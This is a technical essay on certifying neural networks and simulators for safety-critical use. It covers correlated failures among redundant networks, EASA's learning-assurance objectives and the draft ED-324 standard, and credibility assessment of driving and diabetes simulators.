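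In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using several companies' models and three programming languages. They found 429 shared failures among 48 versions, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting still greatly reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million.

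Object detection networks behave much the same way. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on the same images from a driving simulator and examined every pair. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. If two detectors erred independently, their rate of shared errors would be the product of their separate error rates. The last column gives the maximum possible value of this product.

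| Pair of detectors | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD (very different designs) | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 23.9% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 25.0% | 15.6% | 4.1% |

Networks of different designs share fewer errors than similar ones, but even the first pair, which shared the fewest, had errors in common nearly twice as often as independence would predict. The second pair, which most resembles the runway system, consists of a YOLO network and one built on a 50-layer network of the same type as Faster R-CNN's. It shared errors more than three times as often as independence would predict. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, attribute shared errors to the tendency of separately trained networks to learn similar features. When they trained networks to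 form different internal representations of images, the errors overlapped only slightly less.

The runway team's best defence against shared errors is its use of separate image sets. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that two networks of the same design trained on very different image sets shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same set. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) similarly reports that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge, and are least correlated when the data sets differ.

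It is hard to say how different FlightGear and X-Plane images are. The two simulators draw the scene with different software, but the team used the same list of airports, weather types and viewing distances for both. In service the networks would also share one camera, so a smear on the lens or low sun would affect both. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the general point that developers can reduce such common causes of failure, for example by using sensors that work on different principles, but cannot eliminate them.

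The study doesn't establish whether the two networks fail independently. The team took the smooth distribution of box overlaps as a sign that the networks were dissimilar, but overlap measures how closely two answers match, not whether both are wrong. To test independence, they would have had to count the images that both networks got wrong and compare that count with the number expected from their separate error rates. They had little chance of doing so, because Faster R-CNN scored 100% on its test images.

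The second network is still useful, because a pair that shares some errors is much better than one network alone. Aviation's rules for reducing a component's level depend on judgement about common causes rather than a measured correlation. For a warning system at level C, with a pilot watching the same signs, the argument seems reasonable if the developers can show that they looked for common causes, but it does not replace the missing list of derived requirements.

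### What blocks levels B and A

A third version of the sign reader would steer an aircraft with no pilot, which would put it at level B or A. The team has left it for later work. The obstacles are the same four objectives:

- Derived low-level requirements must go to the safety assessment.
- Low-level requirements must trace to high-level ones.
- Tests must cover the low-level requirements.
- Tests must cover the code's structure, which means decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A. A network passes these measures without showing anything.

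Sharing a function between two independent networks avoids the low-level objectives at level C, but not at levels A or B. ARP4754A, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, generally allows two independent components to be assigned one level below the function they share. For a level C function, each network can therefore be level D, where the low-level objectives don't apply. For a level B function each network would need level C, and for a level A function each would need level B, so the objectives would apply to both. The standard also allows one component to carry the full level while the other drops further, but then the first has to be something other than a network, such as a conventional backup.

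Independence is also harder to defend when a failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence. In the level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues listed other possible remedies, which they described as still under evaluation: network coverage measures, random simulated scenarios, and a runtime check that flags an input when neurons leave their normal range.

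### From reading signs to flying

A sign reader is an easier case than a controller because each image has a right answer and the developers can judge each output alone. A controller's output changes its next input, and a poor output may do no harm. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), an aircraft taxis using a network's estimate of its position, and it stayed safe from some positions where the estimate was badly wrong. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies a similar system, in which a camera network guides an uncrewed aircraft down the runway. For such systems, a percentage of correct outputs is a poor substitute for a requirement on where the aircraft goes.

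Comparing two controllers is harder too. Suppose the altitude-hold team trains a second network, and the aircraft is 150 feet too low. One network commands 750 feet per minute and the other 400. Both are acceptable, so the monitor comparing them has to tolerate a difference of at least 350. When the pilot switches on the override, the first network wrongly commands 300 while the second correctly commands zero. The difference is only 300, so the monitor allows the climb. A separate check on the override would catch this, but the team can add such a check only for requirements it has written down.

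The monitor also needs a fallback for when the networks disagree. The sign reader can mark its output as invalid and leave the pilot to read the sign. An altitude hold that stops mid-climb has to hand the aircraft to a pilot or, if none is ready, to a second controller that the authority already trusts.

The level D argument carries over to controllers with little change, as long as they stop learning before they enter service. It helps only where a malfunction would have a minor effect. A cabin-temperature controller might qualify, but the altitude hold is at level A.

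## The rules being written for machine learning in aviation

At level A, a team has to trace its low-level requirements and cover the structure of its code with tests. Both are formalities for a network, so the altitude hold has no route to approval under the existing rules. EASA is therefore writing regulations for machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, is writing an industry standard. The regulations and the standard both rely on learning assurance, which means planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. These checks are meant to give the same confidence as ordinary software assurance.

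In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. At level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, as an altitude hold does with a pilot watching. These levels are unrelated to design assurance levels. The paper lists objectives in the style of DO-178C, along with the evidence EASA expects to accept for many of them. It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

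The paper covers supervised learning, where every training example comes with a right answer. It also covers unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, but only at the lowest level of criticality. The altitude-hold network learned from scores on simulated flights, so it falls outside this scope. A third team could instead train a network of the same size on recordings of test pilots, which log the five inputs beside each climb rate the pilots choose.

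### Two Vs in place of one

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, each checking the level opposite. EASA's process is W-shaped because it has two Vs. The first runs from requirements and data to a tested model, still in the training software. The second converts that model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, and ends with tests on the aircraft's computer.

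| Step | Evidence EASA expects | Closest counterpart in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Written requirements, and a range for every operating condition, reviewed by experts | High-level requirements and their review |
| Data requirements | Written demands on the accuracy, origin, labelling, coverage and independence of the data | Standards for writing low-level requirements |
| Data checks | Proof that the data sets meet those demands | Review of low-level requirements |
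| Training | Recorded settings and results, and a limit on how much worse the model may do in service | Writing the low-level requirements |
| Verification of the trained model | Test results, including small disturbances and adverse conditions | Review of the design, or simulation of it under DO-331 |
| Conversion | A list of every change to the model, with its effect | Review of source code against the design |
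| Verification on the target | The same kinds of test, run on the inference model | Tests of the executable object code |
| Verification of verification | Coverage of the requirements and the ODD | Requirements coverage and structural coverage |

The matches in the last column are approximate, because DO-178C has no objectives for training data.

### Where the network has to work

Like any software team, the third team begins with requirements, but it must also define the ODD in detail. EASA asks for a list of operating parameters with a range for each, traced to the conditions in which the whole aircraft operates. The ranges can depend on one another. For example, the landing gear is never down at 40,000 feet, so the team can mark that combination as infeasible instead of searching for data on it.

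The ODD may be narrower than the aircraft's range of operating conditions. If the network performs poorly above 41,000 feet, the team can cap the ODD at that altitude. The requirements must then include monitoring to detect when the aircraft leaves the ODD or an input looks unlike the training data.

This makes up for some of the missing specification. A reviewer can check a list of conditions for gaps, which nobody can do with a reward formula or a set of recordings. But an ODD doesn't specify what the network should do in those conditions. The team could add "ground-proximity signal flickers" to the list and still have no requirement for how the network should respond.

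### Complete data and representative data

EASA distinguishes completeness from representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain. It is representative if the examples are independent samples that follow the right distribution.

The team can check completeness by dividing the inputs into cells and counting the examples in each, as with the grid of altitude bands described earlier. It can also compress the data to two or three dimensions, plot it and look for gaps. For a simple quantity such as altitude, it can check representativeness with standard statistical tests that compare the recorded distribution with the expected one.

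Images need a different method, because nobody can write down the expected distribution of runway backgrounds. EASA suggests using a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended conditions. The program can be validated by checking that it gives high probabilities to data sets from those conditions and low probabilities to data sets from elsewhere, and neither check requires labelled data.

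The two properties can conflict. Suppose the override comes on in one flight out of 10,000. A representative set of 100,000 flights contains about ten with the override on, too few to fill even the 50 bands of measured altitude. If the team adds hundreds of override flights to fill the bands, the set no longer reflects normal operations, and an average error computed from it no longer predicts the average error in service. A sensible team would keep a representative test set for the average error and a separate set of rare cases.

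Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical methods for these checks. EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* includes a grid for selecting methods. The concept paper's lesson from the project is that teams must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. An applicant can therefore expect to argue with the authority over how much data is enough.

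### When simulated data counts

A team can fill gaps in its data with synthetic examples from models, digital twins (detailed simulations of a particular machine) or virtual sensors. EASA is stricter about the test set, which should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the edge of the flight envelope. For the altitude hold, the team would test cruise on recorded flights and use simulation for a near-stall that no test pilot should fly. In the runway sign study, by contrast, most test images came from a simulator.

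EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate an existing model, usually because the original is too slow or too large to run on board. A surrogate's test set may consist entirely of data from a high-fidelity model. This is reasonable because the original model defines the right answer for a surrogate. The surrogate will copy any errors in how the original represents the aircraft, so the original needs its own evidence.

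The exception depends on the term "high-fidelity", and the data objectives contain no test for it.

### How far a test result carries into service

During training, the team records its choice of network, training algorithm and scoring formula, along with the results. It must show that it can reproduce the training and confirm that the network cannot keep learning in service. EASA does not currently accept systems that learn in service.

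One objective has no equivalent for ordinary software. The applicant must give a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. Such bounds are statements of probability. One of the classic ones, which the concept paper reproduces, is

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern the type of network can fit.

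As a rough estimate, the bound is 0.42 if each command counts as either right or wrong, d equals the altitude-hold network's 4,609 parameters, δ is 1%, and there are 100,000 examples. A network that made no errors in training might therefore still be wrong 42% of the time in service. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 570 million examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

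It therefore points applicants to bounds that come from testing and do not depend on the network's complexity. With 100,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to about half a percentage point at the same confidence. This bound is much tighter, but it requires a second large data set. It also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of service. Successive moments of a single flight are nearly identical, so 100,000 commands from 50 flights provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent cases would. Half a percentage point is still a very large uncertainty for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

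### Testing the model, then testing it again

While the trained model is still on a desktop computer, the team measures its performance on the test set and runs cases derived from the written requirements, as it would for any software. It then checks stability, meaning that small disturbances of the input should cause only small changes in the output. In the block diagram, 20 feet of altimeter noise changes the command by 100 feet per minute. The team has to decide how much more than that it would tolerate from the network, and check that limit across the whole ODD.

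For robustness, EASA wants tests at the corners of the ODD and outside it, as well as adversarial cases. Adversarial cases are inputs that might make the network behave badly but, unlike DO-178C tests, aren't derived from requirements. Structural coverage exposes nothing in a network, so a deliberate search for bad behaviour is a reasonable substitute, though its success depends on how good the search is.

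If the team corrects the network after looking at its test failures, the test set may no longer be valid, and the team may need a new, independent one.

Next, the team converts the model for the aircraft's computer. It must identify each change to the model and show that the result stays within set tolerances, because conversion can introduce errors. EASA then relies on existing rules for developing the software, including AMC 20-115D and, through it, DO-178C. It notes that graphics processors and other AI accelerators will need separate guidance.

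Finally, the team repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model. It also runs requirements-based tests on the target computer, first with the network component alone and then with representative connections to the real sensors. If the team runs all these checks on the target, it doesn't have to analyse the differences between the two platforms. As under DO-331, desktop tests do not replace tests on the target.

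### What the objectives restore and what they rename

The new objectives deal well with mistakes in the data. In the earlier example, the recording software leaves the landing-gear signal stuck at "up", and no objective in DO-178C would lead anyone to look for that bug. EASA requires each data set to be traceable to its source, with every processing step reproducible, and lists the use of a single source as a cause of error. A reviewer following that trace would see that the training and test data came from the same software. Even without the trace, a test set from real flights would probably expose the fault.

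Other losses remain under new names, and derived requirements are the clearest case. EASA requires applicants to send all derived requirements to the safety engineers, as DO-178C does. But it identifies them in the ODD, the data requirements, the choice of network and training settings, the generalisation bounds and the implementation, all of which are decisions that engineers made and wrote down. If the network has learned to climb gently above 35,000 feet, that behaviour appears in none of them, so the safety engineers are not told about it.

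The new traceability links run from data sets to their sources and from the operational design domain (ODD) to the aircraft's operating conditions. They are useful, but they do not connect any part of the trained network to a requirement.

EASA adds a step called verification of verification to build confidence that the network has no unintended behaviour. The team must show that its tests cover all the requirements and the whole ODD, and that it has evaluated performance for every pair of ODD parameters. This is a stronger form of requirements coverage but, like the input grid, it does not replace structural coverage.

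Even on those terms, whether the tests find a fault can depend on the choice of parameters. Suppose the third team's network has the fault from the earlier example and commands a climb when the override is on and the altitude error is large. The team lists selected altitude, measured altitude and the three signals as its ODD parameters, and divides each altitude into 50 bands. It can cover every band with the override on in only 50 tests if the selected and measured altitudes are in the same band in each test. The altitude error is then less than 1,000 feet in all 50. The team can cover the other pairs of altitudes with the override off, so the tests miss the fault. If the team had listed altitude error as a parameter, the rule would have required it to test the override with large errors.

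A separate objective, that the test data cover the whole ODD, might reveal the fault. But it requires only the "necessary level" of completeness, and someone has to decide what that level is.

The rules for off-the-shelf networks raise the same difficulty. An applicant who buys a network and uses only some of its functions must analyse the unused ones and prepare to deactivate them. A programmer can disable an unused option in ordinary code. But if a network detects aircraft, birds and cars, an applicant who needs only the aircraft can ignore the outputs for birds and cars but has to keep the units that produce them, because those units also help to detect aircraft.

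EASA also relies on its explainability objectives to help show that a network has no unintended functions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through the flow-down of requirements.

### From concept paper to regulation

EASA began turning the concept paper into rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. The proposal also responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 2, so it starts from the objectives described above. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. *Navigating the Runway*, an article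 from the trade publisher Halldale, describes the proposed requirements as technology-neutral.

EASA initially opened the consultation for three months, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported, and comments closed in March 2026. EASA had issued no final rules by 10 September, when its rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

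EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, to fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes this as the step that deploys the framework, and in September AVweb reported that it was still to come. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the regulation that sets out EASA's powers, to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

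### The industry standard

The joint committee, which started work in 2019, is writing a single document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The document covers only frozen models from supervised learning, a narrower scope than EASA's. That would include the third team's network, but not a network that learned from scores in a simulator.

The committee finished its seventh draft in 2025 and opened it for public comment from 1 August to mid-September, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. Slides for an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that target, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December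 2026.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a "process standard" for products implementing AI. By October 2026, its title had changed to "development and assurance considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning. The new wording does not necessarily make the document weaker, since the full title of DO-178C also uses "considerations" and applicants treat that document as mandatory.

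The delay also matters to EASA, because its concept paper leaves many details to this committee. EASA expects, for instance, to refine its demands on data quality as the industry standard progresses. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. An applicant in 2026 therefore knows the objectives fairly well but has to negotiate how to meet them.

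### Why reinforcement learning is left out

Many learned controllers, including the second team's altitude hold, are trained with reinforcement learning. The committee is covering reinforcement learning in a separate report, a "gap analysis" against ED-324, with a target date of 30 June 2027. A gap analysis identifies what a standard lacks, so the missing parts will have to be written afterward.

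EASA has moved a little faster. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on symbols and logic, and systems with little or no human supervision. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper under its current plan. It is still guidance, and the regulation it would feed into is at an earlier stage.

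Reinforcement learning is hard to add to the objectives in Issue 2, which are written for teams that collect and check their data before training. In reinforcement learning, the network's commands determine which situations it meets, so its training data changes as it learns. Early in training the simulated aircraft flies erratically, and later it mostly flies smoothly near the selected altitude. The team therefore has no fixed training set to check for completeness beforehand.

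The situations also come without right answers, so the team has no labels to review and cannot compute an error for each example. It could instead score whole flights and bound the average score. Tracing data to its source works well for recordings, but here it would lead back to a simulator, and a flaw in the simulator's model of the aircraft would affect every example.

The later half of the W applies much better, because requirements-based tests, stability, robustness, conversion and checks on the target are all relevant to a frozen network regardless of how it was trained. The gap is in the data objectives, and filling it would mean scrutinizing the simulator as closely as EASA now scrutinizes data sets.

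### Old standards with limits, or a new standard

The FAA has published less detail about its approach than EASA has. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, reports that both agencies are developing guidance to adapt existing safety standards, emphasizing model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report that appeared in the US Department of Transportation's online library in June 2026, goes further and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system while it operates. The report's recommendations do not bind the FAA, and the research ended in September 2024, before the draft of ED-324 went out for comment.

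Others think the existing standards are enough if applicants accept limits on use. Dmitriev et al. and Sridhar et al. did so by keeping to low-criticality functions or adding a monitor. On this view, the system around a frozen network can contain the network's mistakes, and applicants can start without waiting for a standards committee.

The weak point of DO-178C is its treatment of data. A level D applicant could meet every objective with a few hundred images from four airports, without showing that the images are representative of the airports where the aircraft will fly. A careful authority would ask for that evidence anyway, but each applicant would then negotiate separately what was sufficient. This seems reason enough for a new standard, even at the lowest levels.

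In practice the two positions overlap. EASA leaves software development to DO-178C and verification of the complete system to the existing aviation standard for systems, and adds its own limits, such as the ban on learning in service. The main disagreement is over levels A and B, where advocates of a new standard hope that enough evidence about data and training can make up for a network nobody can interpret. The objectives published so far do not support that hope. They make it much less likely that a network learned from bad data, but they give reviewers no dependable way to find unintended functions. The altitude hold would still have to be protected by limits outside the network.

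## How a simulator of the physical world earns credibility

Aviation rules mostly don't specify how good a simulator must be before a team may train or test a controller in it. Regulators of road vehicles and medical devices, by contrast, ask for a credibility assessment, a structured judgement of whether a simulator is good enough for one particular use.

A car that has to stop makes a simple example. Suppose a manufacturer wants to simulate how its automated car brakes for a stationary vehicle ahead. Its simulator needs only two numbers, the delay before the brakes take hold and the steady deceleration after that:

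stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Real simulators for automated driving also model tyres, cameras, weather and other drivers, but the steps for justifying them are the same.

### The European rules for simulated roads

The detailed legal example is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how a manufacturer can show that a simulator is credible. It names five properties:

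| Property | What the assessor asks | For the braking simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can it do, and what risks come with using it? | It handles dry, level roads and knows nothing about ice |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce measured data? | Its distances match track tests within a stated error |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound and robust? | The program solves the formula properly |
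| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Users know not to enter a wet road |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the assessment? | The car's ODD contains the speeds and roads it models |

The manufacturer supports these properties with evidence on five factors:

- Management: the manufacturer keeps every version that produced certification data and links each result to its version.
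- The team's experience: the people who validate the simulator and the people who use it both need training.
- Description: the manufacturer writes down the simulator's purpose, assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty.
- Data pedigree: records show where the data came from, how good it is and how engineers used it to set the model's parameters.
- Verification, validation and uncertainty: the manufacturer checks the program, compares it with reality and estimates how far its results could be off.

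The statement that the authority may not "substitute its judgment" on the team's competence "with that of the manufacturer" is ambiguous. Read literally, it stops the authority from simply deferring to the manufacturer, but the drafters may have meant that the authority should not overrule the manufacturer.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets no accuracy threshold for simulators. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, voluntary guidance from the European Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain that simulators vary too much for common thresholds to be meaningful. The manufacturer therefore proposes a threshold, justifies it and documents the whole case in a "simulation handbook" for the authority. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, and the authority may run physical tests of its own.

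Part 4 is still in its original form. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mostly added rules for automated valet parking. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July of a wider draft regulation on automated driving, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. WP.29's *ADS* (2026), a June proposal for the companion global regulation, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

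### Checking one simulated stop

The manufacturer first states that the simulator will be used to show whether the car stops in time on dry, level roads at 40 to 80 km/h. A simulator good enough for this could still be useless for judging passenger comfort, which depends on how sharply the braking begins.

The next stage is verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Suppose the program moves the car forward in steps of 0.1 seconds instead of using the formula, each time using the speed at the start of the step. The car is slowing down, so every step carries it slightly too far. From 80 km/h the error adds up to 1.1 metres. Steps of 0.01 seconds cut it to 0.11 metres, which engineers can confirm by comparing the result with the exact formula.

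Then the team calibrates the model by adjusting its parameters to fit measurements. On the test track the car takes 14.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 27.5 metres from 70 km/h. A delay of about 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared reproduce both distances. This agreement is no evidence that the model is accurate, because the team chose the parameters to produce it.

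Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating on scenarios the team did not use for calibration, so validation needs different stops. For single values, such as the peak of a signal, they suggest the relative error, which is the gap between the measured and simulated values as a percentage of the measured one. Suppose the manufacturer has justified a limit of 5% on this error.

| Speed | Simulated | Measured | Relative error |
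|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | 10.1 m | 2.0% |
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | 21.1 m | 1.9% |
| 80 km/h | 35.3 m | 36.6 m | 3.6% |

All three pass, but the real car needed more room than the simulated one every time. The relative error does not show the direction of the gap, so a manufacturer who reads only the last column would miss that the simulator errs on the dangerous side.

The table also shows why verification has to come before validation. With the coarse steps of 0.1 seconds, the program would have predicted 36.4 metres from 80 km/h, an error of only 0.5%. It would have looked more accurate than the correct program because a numerical mistake happened to cancel a physical one.

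A simulator can match a single measurement, such as stopping distance, because its errors cancel out. For example, its brakes may respond too late and then grip too hard. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole recordings, for example by taking the typical gap between the measured and simulated speeds at each moment. They also note that one track run and one run of a deterministic simulator give no confidence interval, so testers should repeat the physical test.

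The team changes one parameter at a time to find which ones need the most care. At 80 km/h, a 10% weaker deceleration adds 3.4 metres to the stopping distance, while a 10% longer delay adds only 0.4 metres. The team then measures how much each parameter varies over repeated stops. If the deceleration ranges from 7.5 to 8.5 m/s² and the delay from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds, the car needs between 32.4 and 38.5 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 37 metres from an obstacle, the simulator's central estimate is that it stops with 1.7 metres to spare, but with the weakest deceleration and longest delay it hits the obstacle. Under the regulation, the manufacturer should add a safety margin for this variation, here about 3.2 metres.

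Finally, the team declares the envelope, the range of conditions in which people may use the results. Here it is dry, level roads at 40 to 80 km/h. If someone enters 100 km/h anyway, the simulator returns 53.8 metres without any warning. On the track the car takes 59.5 metres to stop, because its brakes fade as they heat up. The error is 9.6%, almost twice the limit, and it would have been hard to predict from the three good results.

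The regulation should be clearer about using a simulator outside the conditions in which it was validated. It calls for enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but no set of stops from speeds below 80 km/h could establish that for stops from 100 km/h. The guidance is more realistic because it treats the validation domain as limited by the available real-world data and says the manufacturer should state how far any use goes beyond it.

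### Rigour in proportion to risk

Engineers who only want a rough idea of which stops to try on the track don't need to work through every step in full. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, scales the effort to how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad the result of a wrong decision would be.

Ciuffo and colleagues adapt its scales for cars. Influence is highest, or "controlling", when nobody has test data for the real system or a similar one and no other model exists. It is negligible when there is plenty of data on the real system in its real environment. Consequences run from negligible to catastrophic. Together, the two ratings determine whether a full credibility assessment is necessary, optional at the authority's discretion, or unnecessary for each use of a simulator. The EU regulation has the same three classes.

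NASA also grades each part of the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 4 means that all the simulator's outputs match the real system's across its full range in its real operating environment. Level 3 requires all the key outputs to match in a representative environment. A braking simulator validated on a test track would get level 3 at best.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applied the same idea to medical devices in its 2018 standard, V&V 40. The user starts with a question, such as whether a heart valve frame will crack, and then defines the context of use, which is what the model will contribute to the answer. Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The user then sets a goal for each part of the evidence, such as how many physical samples to test and how closely the results must match, with stricter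 goals for higher model risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, built on this method in its November 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models. The guidance accepts several kinds of evidence besides bench tests, including comparisons with patient data. It covers models based on physics or physiology but not standalone machine learning models. It would therefore help an applicant who tests a learned insulin controller on a simulated patient to show that the patient model is credible, but not that the controller is.

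Under risk scaling, the evidence the braking simulator needs depends on how it is used. If engineers use it to pick 20 scenarios for the track, a wrong result wastes a day. If they use it in place of a track test, a wrong result could kill a pedestrian, so they need much stronger evidence. This seems the right principle, but it is awkward to apply because manufacturers most want simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to test, where the simulator's influence is highest and real data for validation is hardest to get.

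### Virtual patients in place of animals

The FDA's best-known decision about a simulator came ten years before V&V 40 and concerned the artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes. They need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, low blood glucose that can lead to unconsciousness and death. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and a control algorithm decides the dose. Developers used to test such algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

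Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe the alternative that the universities of Virginia and Padova built. It has three parts that surround the controller:

- Virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of equations for how meals, insulin and the liver change blood glucose, with 26 free parameters that differ from patient to patient.
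- A sensor model: it adds the lag between blood and the fluid under the skin, a calibration error and random noise, to imitate three commercial sensors.
- A pump model: it delivers insulin in small steps, as two commercial pumps do, and delays its arrival in the blood.

The team checked that the virtual patients reproduced the spread of insulin responses in real children and adults, glucose recordings from children in a clinical study, and recordings from adults in whom doctors had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

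For one type of sensor, Kovatchev and colleagues compared simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors were under 10 mg/dl in 68.5% of the real readings and 66.7% of the simulated ones, and the two distributions did not differ significantly in a statistical test. This is decent evidence, but the test compared only the sizes of the errors and not their order in time, which also matters to a controller. The researchers also do not report whether they had used the same 56 sensors to build the error model. If they had, the comparison would be closer to calibration than to validation.

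Simulation also allowed experiments that nobody could run on people. In one, the pump jams and empties its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. The glucose of a very insulin-sensitive patient falls from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes, while that of a very insensitive patient takes more than two hours. A designer can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

According to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers on 18 January 2008. On 17 April it allowed a human trial based on simulation alone, and an ethics committee in Padova did the same on 20 May. UVA Health's *artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes* credits the FDA's decision with cutting development from several years to six months.

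*Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) compared an algorithm designed entirely in simulation with ordinary pump treatment in adults. According to the published summary, episodes of hypoglycaemia at night fell from 23 to 5, and time in the target range overnight rose from 64% to 78%.

Not everyone accepts simulation as a substitute for animal tests. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* reports tests of a controller on live animals, on the grounds that simulation cannot include every disturbance of a real test. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a few animals do. Both points seem right, because they concern different errors. Testing on rats can expose a blocked tube that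 nobody thought to simulate, but it reveals little about how a child who is sensitive to insulin differs from an adult who is not.

By the later standards of V&V 40, the simulator's influence on the decision was about as high as it could be, because there were no animal data on the controller. But the decision allowed only a clinical trial, in which doctors could watch the patients and step in, and not the sale of the controller. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and that it would be premature to call the simulator FDA-approved.

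### What the virtual patients got wrong

The simulator's main faults came to light after the FDA had accepted it, as researchers compared it with more patients.

| Version | Known limits | What the next version changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Too little hypoglycaemia; no change in the body's response during the day | Glucose now falls faster once it is already low; added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose; discarded implausible virtual patients |
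| 2013 | Still no change during the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner | Added daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the early-morning rise in glucose |

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that in 2008 reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept that joint variation and shifted the averages to represent diabetic adults, then shifted them again for adolescents and children. Under the EU factors, this is a weakness in data pedigree that a manufacturer would have to declare.

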